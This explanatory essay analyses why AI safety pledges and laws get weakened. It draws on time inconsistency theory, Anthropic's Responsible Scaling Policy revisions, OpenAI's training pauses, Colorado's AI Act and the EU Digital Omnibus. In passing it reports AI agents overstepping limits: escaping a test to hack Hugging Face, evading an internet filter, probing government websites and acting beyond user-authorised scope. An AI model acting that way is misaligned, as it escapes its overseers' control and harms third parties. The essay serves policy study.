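# Designing AI safety commitments and regulations that resist being rolled back

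## What rollback is and why safety rules are exposed to it

Safety rules for advanced AI are company pledges and laws meant to keep the most capable AI models from doing serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Most of these rules are a few years old, and their makers have already weakened some. Rollback is any later change that weakens a safety rule, including open repeal and quieter changes such as a later deadline or an agency that stops enforcing the rule.

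Attitudes toward AI regulation have changed quickly. In 2023 OpenAI publicly asked governments to license powerful models, and world governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US federal government has since come to oppose states' attempts to regulate such models, and how international summits have shifted their focus to investment and adoption. Outside reviewers also found that leading developers had quietly retreated from some of their promises, according to Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

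### Who makes the rules

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, wrote many of the rules that bind them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

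A key part of these frameworks is the if-then commitment, which says that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the company holds the model back until Y is ready. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a worked example. The condition is a model whose coaching would give a malicious person with some money and a few months, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain it. A company that cannot meet these requirements should not deploy the model or even keep it. People who disagree about whether such models are near can all sign such a commitment, because it requires little beyond testing until the condition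 is met.

Governments write the rest of the rules. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. South Korea's national act sets duties for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 2024, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with it. Groups of states have mostly relied on guidance and voluntary reporting, such as the G7's reporting framework and a guide from the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN.

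Company rules and state laws depend on each other. CSIS found that the most burdensome state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If a law requires a company to publish a framework but lets it decide most of the contents, the company can in effect weaken the legal requirements by rewriting the framework.

### Durability, strictness and compliance

Durability is how likely a rule is to keep its force over time. Strictness is how much the rule requires, and a strict rule can be short-lived. Colorado passed a demanding AI Act in 2024 but replaced it with a law based on notices in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

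California's SB 53 is a mild rule that has held so far. It applies only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and it leaves outside audits optional. OpenAI opposed it. In August 2026, after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The governor had signed it only eleven months before, so its survival is weak evidence that it will last. Two cases also don't show that mildness makes a rule last, because people who have little reason to oppose a mild rule may also have little reason to defend it.

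Compliance is also separate from durability. A company can ignore a pledge that stays on its website, or it can edit the pledge and may then comply fully with the new version. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that companies fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. That finding is about compliance, and it would hold even if the commitments had never been changed.

### The forms that rollback takes

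Several of the forms of rollback below leave the rule's text unchanged. The clearest examples of narrower definitions and softer verbs come from bills that legislators were still drafting. Strictly, weakening a bill is dilution rather than rollback, but the same edit to a law in force would be rollback.

- Repeal: the rule-maker withdraws the rule, with or without a milder substitute, as in Colorado.
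- Postponement: a duty to report incidents from January 2027 becomes (to take an invented case) a duty to report them from January 2029.
- Narrower definitions: New York's legislators took distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, out of the wording of the state's RAISE Act before it became final.
- Softer verbs: "will" becomes "may". California's legislators put a duty to hire an outside evaluator into SB 53 and then took it out again, so that developers need only disclose whether they used one.
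- Non-enforcement: US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating a data-centre company for suspected chip smuggling, until lawyers for the chipmaker Nvidia contacted them and the case went to another department. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, take this account from the New York Times; the Commerce Department maintains that it followed proper procedure.
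- Failure to update: US export rules kept certain chips from Chinese AI developers, who could still rent computing power on the same chips in overseas data centres until the Commerce Department addressed the gap in November 2026.
- Override by a higher authority: an executive order of December 2025 directed the US attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.

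Repeal and override tend to be public, so opponents can organise against them. In July 2025, for example, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Non-enforcement and failure to update need no vote. An agency can let a rule fade by doing nothing, and outsiders may take years to notice, so a rule protected only against repeal is still exposed to rollback.

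### Time inconsistency

Some rollback is done in bad faith, and some follows an election that brings in people with other goals, as appears to have happened with US federal policy after 2024. But a rule-maker can also abandon a rule with the same goals as before, no new information and no dishonesty. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained that this can happen when a plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that the action that was best to announce in advance is no longer the best one to take when its date arrives.

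One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for levees. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they can see that once the houses are standing, it will make sense for the government to protect them. So they build, and the government puts up the levees. The government did what was best in the circumstances at each moment and still ended up with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

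The same thing can happen to a safety pledge. Suppose a frontier developer promises that if its next model turns out to be dangerous, it will hold the model back until safeguards are ready. The company gains 10 today if people believe the promise, because lawmakers put off a stricter law and careful researchers are willing to work there. If it later has to hold the model back, it will lose 6.

| | Gained today | Paid when the model arrives | Total |
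|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise believed and kept | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Promise believed and broken | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Promise that nobody believes, then broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise believed and broken, with a penalty of 7 | 10 | −7 | 3 |

The promise is worth making today, because 4 is better than 0. Once the model arrives, the company already has the 10, so it would rather break its word than give up 6. If lawmakers and researchers can foresee this, they will not believe the promise. The company's freedom to change its mind then leaves it with 0 instead of 4.

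Kydland and Prescott state this with two periods. Let π₂ be the policy in the second period, x₁ and x₂ what other people decide in each period, and S the value of the whole outcome. People choose x₁ partly by what they expect π₂ to be. A planner who fixes π₂ in advance therefore counts its effect on those early decisions, which is

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

A planner who chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives leaves this term out, because x₁ has already happened. In general, the two planners agree only if the term is zero, which happens when early decisions do not depend on the later policy or do not affect the outcome. In the pledge example, x₁ is the trust that lawmakers and researchers extend, and it is worth 10. Kydland and Prescott state that short-sightedness does not cause the problem, and that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for it to arise.

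Economists have since applied the idea to other fields; Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer, includes bank regulation among its examples. If-then commitments for AI seem especially exposed to rollback. Their condition is met when a model has become very capable, which is probably also when the model would earn the most and the company would lose the most by waiting. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

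The LessWrong essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what a person might have written in 2020: pause development if an AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour, or pretends to share its developers' aims. The essay argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and that companies should therefore pause. A developer who had made such a commitment could defend dropping it by saying that the 2020 condition was crude, and that researchers have since learned which of these behaviours matter. That may well be true, but a developer would also say it if the only change were that they had more to lose by stopping.

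### What makes a commitment credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. In the last row of the table, the company faces a penalty of 7 for breaking its promise, so it ends up with 3 if it breaks the promise and 4 if it keeps it. Others can see in advance that the company will keep its promise, and because it does, no one has to collect the penalty.

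The penalty for breaking a promise has to exceed what the company would lose by keeping it when it falls due, whatever the parties expected when they signed. If a rival launches first and the loss from waiting rises from 6 to 9, a penalty of 7 is no longer enough. The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If outsiders notice only half of all breaches, the expected penalty falls from 7 to 3.5, which is less than even the original loss of 6. This is one reason Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that anyone can tell when a policymaker departs from them.

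The promiser must also be unable to cancel the penalty, and safety frameworks are weak on this point because companies can rewrite their own. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after a model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A rewrite can make a framework stricter, and this one came with new monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs. But a company can later loosen its framework by the same procedure. For economic policy, Kydland and Prescott suggested using delay as a safeguard. Congress could legislate rules that take effect only after two years, by which point the temptation of the moment would usually have passed.

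Another way to prevent rollback is to make the commitment cheaper to keep. If the company builds its safeguards early, so that holding the model back costs 2 instead of 6, a penalty of 3 is enough. The early work also costs money, but the company spends it before it is tempted to break the commitment. If-then commitments can encourage this early work. Anthropic, for example, has said that its security and other safety teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety level in time.

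### When a rule ought to change

Making a rule durable is good only if the rule itself is good or someone can correct it. So far we have assumed that the promise was worth keeping. Suppose instead that by the time the model arrives, the company has learned that the promised safeguard does nothing. A penalty of 7 would still make the company spend 6 on it, and nobody would be any safer.

This objection is serious for AI because so much of the underlying knowledge is new. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence leave society unprotected. The Carnegie Endowment primer, which argues for if-then commitments, concedes that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two. CSIS points out that models above the computing thresholds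 in AI laws may turn out to be harmless, while more efficient training may produce dangerous models below them.

A ban on new safety rules can also be durable. One federal proposal would stop states from adding certain AI rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

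This doesn't overturn the argument from time inconsistency, which supports good rules but not necessarily permanent ones. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to compare the likely effects of different rules before anyone adopted one. Their other everyday example, the patent, is a firm promise with an end date. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled its patent, but hardly anyone proposes this because inventors would stop expecting protection. Instead, people debate how many years a patent should last. Kydland and Prescott also allowed policymakers to change a rule quickly in an emergency, but they did not say who should decide what counts as one.

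## How company safety pledges have held up

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The policy is the longest public record of how a frontier developer treats its own promises. Changes to it can also spread, because many other companies modelled their frameworks on it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI.

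### A promise to pause, with an exception

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to what a model could do. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the safeguards were not ready. The promise lasted until 2026, though its wording changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public promise to hold back catastrophically dangerous models until Anthropic's safeguards made the risk acceptable.

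Anthropic had also left itself an escape clause, a provision that lets a party suspend a duty under stated conditions. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024, version 2 widened the clause to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate.

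The 2023 condition might never have been met, but the 2024 condition required only one careless competitor near the frontier, which is fairly normal in a competitive industry. The clause made the whole policy conditional in principle, but it was in a footnote, and many people still believed that Anthropic had bound itself to pause. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them. As in the earlier pledge example, Anthropic gained the trust that comes with a firm promise even though its promise was conditional.

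Anthropic also loosened some smaller commitments. Version 2 lengthened the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. A review had found that the latest round was three days late, and Anthropic (2026) says a longer interval would prevent rushed tests. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time the company built models at the current one. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

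In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains the change to its insider rule by saying that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, much more than from the few employees able to steal the model. That is plausible, and the same series of revisions added new capability thresholds and internal reports. Still, the insider rule and the testing interval both became easier to meet at about the time Anthropic had to meet them.

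### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

The larger break came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still publishes the stricter recommendations for the industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
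|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | In force | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | A company commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the industry |
| A model that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | Anthropic must write a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold dropped; a higher one remains |
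| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Public account of risk | Reports on particular models | A Risk Report on all public models, and the riskier internal ones, every three to six months |

Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures. It must explain in a Risk Report why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If that reasoning relies on competitors imposing similar risks anyway, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the report.

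Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards it already had in place. It rolled back future duties, which had burdened it relatively little so far and were about to burden it much more. For example, it dropped the researcher threshold. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold but that confidently ruling it out was becoming more difficult. The timing fits the theory of time inconsistency fairly well. Some evidence counts against reading the change as mere convenience, though. Anthropic published a report on that model's sabotage risks without waiting for the threshold, and the main author of the rewrite had been arguing for it since February 2025.

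The rewrite also changed Anthropic's default. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had nothing similar. It now starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because Anthropic's default is then the weaker safeguards instead of the strong ones.

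In version 3.4, Anthropic spells out three commitments that depend on what competitors do. They include matching commitments, which are promises to adopt a safeguard if others adopt it too. Two of the three apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
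- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

If even one careless competitor has a highly capable model, Anthropic therefore no longer has a duty to delay until it matches its careful competitors.

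### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, has given the fullest defence of it. He thinks unilateral promises to pause were never a good idea. His argument has four main premises.

1. Competitors would not stop. Some companies are not far behind the leaders, and Karnofsky expects them to treat a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity. Anthropic would lose its position, along with its influence on safety research and policy, and the world would be no safer.
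2. The evidence will stay in a grey zone for a long time. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that its models added little to the risk of a weapons attack. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that pauses in this position can't prove that there is an emergency, so it looks alarmist and moves nobody.
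3. The next safeguards were out of reach. People generally took the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves for models that Anthropic's leaders thought could plausibly arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build this in time without stopping development, possibly for years.
4. Rigid tiers distorted the assessment of risk. A finding that a model had crossed a line could have forced a very damaging pause, so staff felt pressure to find that it had not, or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he says that he felt this pressure himself.

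Karnofsky concludes that a company should make promises that are ambitious but achievable, and should describe its risks candidly without being penalised for it. His example of a promise that worked is ASL-3. To meet it, Anthropic's researchers built classifiers that screen conversations for weapons-related content, and many teams had to cooperate to put them into the company's products. He believes Anthropic's products would not have become this hard to misuse without something very much like the policy. Karnofsky helped to design the policy, so his account isn't independent, but it describes a pledge that changed what a company did before any disaster had happened.

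Much of the argument depends on the premise about competitors. A promise to pause until a safeguard exists is meant to apply while the safeguard is missing, so the difficulty of building it counts against the promise only if pausing would do little good. The old policy already had an escape clause to deal with competitors, so the company could arguably have kept the promise and used the clause when the time came.

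Karnofsky replies that other developers would learn from this that a company can scrap its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient, and that nobody does anything about it. He prefers that companies revise their commitments early and argue for the changes openly. Williams and Freund add that a company that needs the clause to continue has a reason to argue that its models add little to the total risk, even when they add a lot.

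The grey-zone premise has since been partly tested. OpenAI asked for a stricter California law within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, so companies can become alarmed suddenly. But it took a break-in to cause that alarm, and careful measurement of what models can do had not had the same effect, which is roughly what Karnofsky expected.

His point about distortion seems the hardest to dismiss, because it amounts to an insider admitting that his own company's risk findings were under pressure. Anthropic's remedy was to remove the consequence of crossing a line, but it could instead have kept the consequence and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the line. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that no well-established organisation existed to review its risk reports. That objection has since weakened. By November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic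 using AI to speed up its own development?*, the nonprofit evaluator METR had spent eleven weeks investigating the company's internal research.

### The critics

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, then came to view it more favourably. Their main worry was that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They doubt that a report admitting to high risk would attract the same scrutiny from the public, and perhaps regulators, as breaking the promise would have. They also expected other companies to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without adding transparency. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

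On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, partly because they had never expected it to pause. They think little was lost because the old promise was worth little, so their verdict is less comforting than it sounds. They suggest easy promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

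Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) goes through harsher complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Another is that it wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Williams and Freund say Anthropic uses the same document to meet its legal obligations. If Calvin's description is right, Anthropic can loosen its better-known policy without changing the one it uses to comply with the law.

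Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with his own list, which included the company's support for SB 53, its strict biology filters and its delay of the Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these required substantial sacrifices. They are good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety in some cases, but someone drafting a commitment wants to know whether it will do so when it would rather not.

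One reader who replied to Karnofsky had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more dismayed that Karnofsky seemed to take no responsibility for the lack of regulation. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that if only regulation can solve the problem of competitors, then by Anthropic's own logic it should push harder for regulation, and they thought its efforts fell short. Frontier developers help shape the political climate, which Karnofsky treats as given.

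### The new policy in use

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. Version 3.2 gave the company's oversight trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 required the fully unredacted reports to go to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic has now defined the threshold for automated research three different ways in 2026, and it admits in its changelog that the threshold has been hard to define.

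Anthropic's threshold is met when AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, largely because AI does more of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the company's wording about this threshold through the filings for its stock-market listing. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR had put the pace at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8.

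Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took its threshold from the old policy's highest level for AI research, so the two can be roughly compared. Karnofsky reads the old policy as requiring a unilateral pause or slowdown after a finding at that level, unless Anthropic used its escape clause. Under the new policy, Anthropic does not have to stop, but it must log and monitor its critical AI development work, run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment, and publish the results with outside review.

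Karnofsky predicted that a company would find it easier to admit to danger once doing so did it less harm, and Anthropic did admit to danger. But this is a weak test of candour, because a company that is selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks, and some investors may have taken the news as good. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, accuses Anthropic of telling potential investors that self-improving AI is its competitive advantage. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

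The non-binding Roadmap has had some early success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months early, the company met its goal of developing an automated method that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic had set the goal with "moderate confidence" that it could reach it, and judged the result itself. The result shows that the company can meet an achievable goal without facing a penalty for missing it, but is little evidence of how it would handle goals that required giving up a product launch.

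Anthropic delayed its next model after giving up its promise to pause. On 30 November Amodei announced that the first main stage of training, planned for November, would wait until January. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. He said no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

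Anthropic's delay shows that a company can pause without having promised to. The company also decides how long to pause, and Anthropic chose a waiting period less than a quarter as long as its own chief executive thought right. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) states that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic's delay is evidence only about whether developers are willing.

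### Pledges at other companies

Anthropic explains its changes more fully than it has to, so it may not be typical. Two studies from 2025 give a wider view. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the eight promises that the White House first obtained from developers in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric and gave credit only for what companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

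A company that protects its weights well but doesn't say so publicly would also score zero, and it may have decent security reasons for its silence. But anyone who wants to rely on the promise can't distinguish that company from one that fails to protect its weights.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed what companies had promised, rather than whether they complied. They rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They also compared versions of the same company's framework and found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened theirs without explaining why. The paper came out in December 2025, before Anthropic's version 3.0, so that rewrite can't have prompted these changes. Some companies were already lowering their commitments without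 Anthropic's example, which Williams and Freund feared others would follow, and they explained less than Anthropic did. Unexplained changes are harder to contest because outsiders have to find them and then guess the reason.

### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a developer will sometimes stop work even when that is expensive. On 7 August 2026, less than a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of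 reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, until 28 August.

In September, OpenAI announced another pause, this time in all other training and testing of its most capable models, after an agent in training slipped past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

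OpenAI's earlier pledge probably helped shape its decision to restrict work on Astra in August, at least by giving staff an agreed threshold to cite. The 2025 version of the company's framework requires safeguards during development for any model at the critical level, and OpenAI used the framework's own term when it restricted the work.

The rest looks more like a response to the incidents. If the pledge had caused the pauses, they would probably have started when a test result crossed a threshold and ended when specified safeguards were ready. The September pause started after an agent did something alarming. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 was its behaviour, while the framework's thresholds mostly concern capability. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in August, so it was hardly a fixed constraint that summer. This does not prove that OpenAI would have acted the same way without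 a framework, and there is no comparable developer that had the same incident but no pledge.

OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Techkoll, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

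## How AI laws have held up

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, but changing a law usually takes a vote. Even so, lawmakers have weakened two of the most ambitious AI laws, those of Colorado and the European Union, before their main requirements took effect. A new US president cancelled the federal government's main order on AI safety, and his administration then began trying to override state laws.

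### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, healthcare and similar matters. The law, SB 24-205, covered everyday uses of AI rather than the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators had been trying to revise it ever since, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

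The first rollback came in 2025, when Colorado legislators couldn't agree on amendments to the state's AI law and so postponed its start to 30 June 2026. Governor Polis convened a working group that autumn to find a replacement. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the remaining steps took place within five weeks.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court. The US Justice Department filed its own complaint on 24 April, an attempt by a higher authority to override the act. The department argued that the disclosure duties compelled companies to speak, that the discrimination duties forced them to take account of race and sex, and that the act as a whole was too burdensome.

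No judge ruled on those arguments. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who is responsible for enforcing the act, reached an agreement with xAI, which a magistrate judge approved on 27 April. xAI would wait to ask for an injunction until Colorado had adopted final rules under the act or any law that replaced it. In return, Weiser would not enforce the act or investigate violations until two weeks after the court decided on that request.

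Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 act never applied to anyone.

| Duty in the 2024 act | In the 2026 replacement |
|---|---|
| Prevent discriminatory results | Dropped, though older discrimination laws still apply |
| Assess each system's impact and run a risk-management programme | Dropped |
| Make disclosures to the attorney general | Dropped |
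| Tell people whenever they are dealing with an AI system | Narrowed to systems that materially influence consequential decisions |
| Developers document their systems for the businesses that use them | Kept for uses, training data, limits and instructions; dropped for testing methods and discrimination risks |
| Explain an unfavourable decision to the person affected | Kept in a simpler form, within 30 days |
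| Let that person correct their data and ask for human review | Kept, with review only where "commercially reasonable" |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also allows only the attorney general to enforce its new duties. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take an extra two-fifths of one employee's time. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. This requirement expires automatically, so the law will become stricter unless legislators intervene. But the attorney general's duty to report each year on enforcement is in the same subsection, so it will expire too, after only two reports.

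Another law firm's analysis on Mondaq calls the White House's executive order of December 2025 perhaps the most significant cause of the repeal. Legislators had already postponed the act and Polis had convened his working group by then, so the order can't have started the process. It may well have hastened the repeal, since the Justice Department filed its complaint under the order's instruction to challenge state laws. The same analysis describes a sustained campaign by technology companies and business groups, who argued that the act's definitions were too broad and its costs too high.

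The 2024 act's three main sponsors, Robert Rodriguez, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, also sponsored its weaker replacement. They may have preferred a weaker law to a long fight over a stronger one. But xAI's case is still pending and could delay the new law too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

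The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. Its most extensive duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or assess loans, and most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Euronews (2025) reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year earlier.

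The Commission's plan would have let the high-risk duties start as soon as the technical standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines in case they were late. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, turned those deadlines into fixed start dates, hoping this would be clearer, according to the legal news service Out-Law. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties had been due to begin.

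| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on sale got four more months to mark their output |
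| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and border control | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

EU officials said the delay was "about timing, not watering down the law", The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, promised simpler rules "without lowering the bar on safety", according to the trade site Finance Connect. The official reason for the delay is plausible. The standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them. But it wasn't companies that had missed those deadlines. When a duty can't work without further documents, the people responsible for writing them can postpone it just by being slow.

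The officials' claim is hard to square with the regulation's text, which changes several duties as well as their dates.

- The high-risk duties generally don't apply to a design that was on the market before they start, unless the company changes it significantly. The Omnibus moved this cut-off along with the start date. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore go on selling the same design for years without meeting the duties. Under the old date it would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.
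- Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level.
- The definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether a system in a product counts as high-risk, now depends partly on what the provider intends the component to do. It still includes components whose failure would endanger people.
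- A provider that decides its own system is not high-risk no longer has to publish a summary of its grounds. It must still document the assessment and show it to the authorities on request.
- The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

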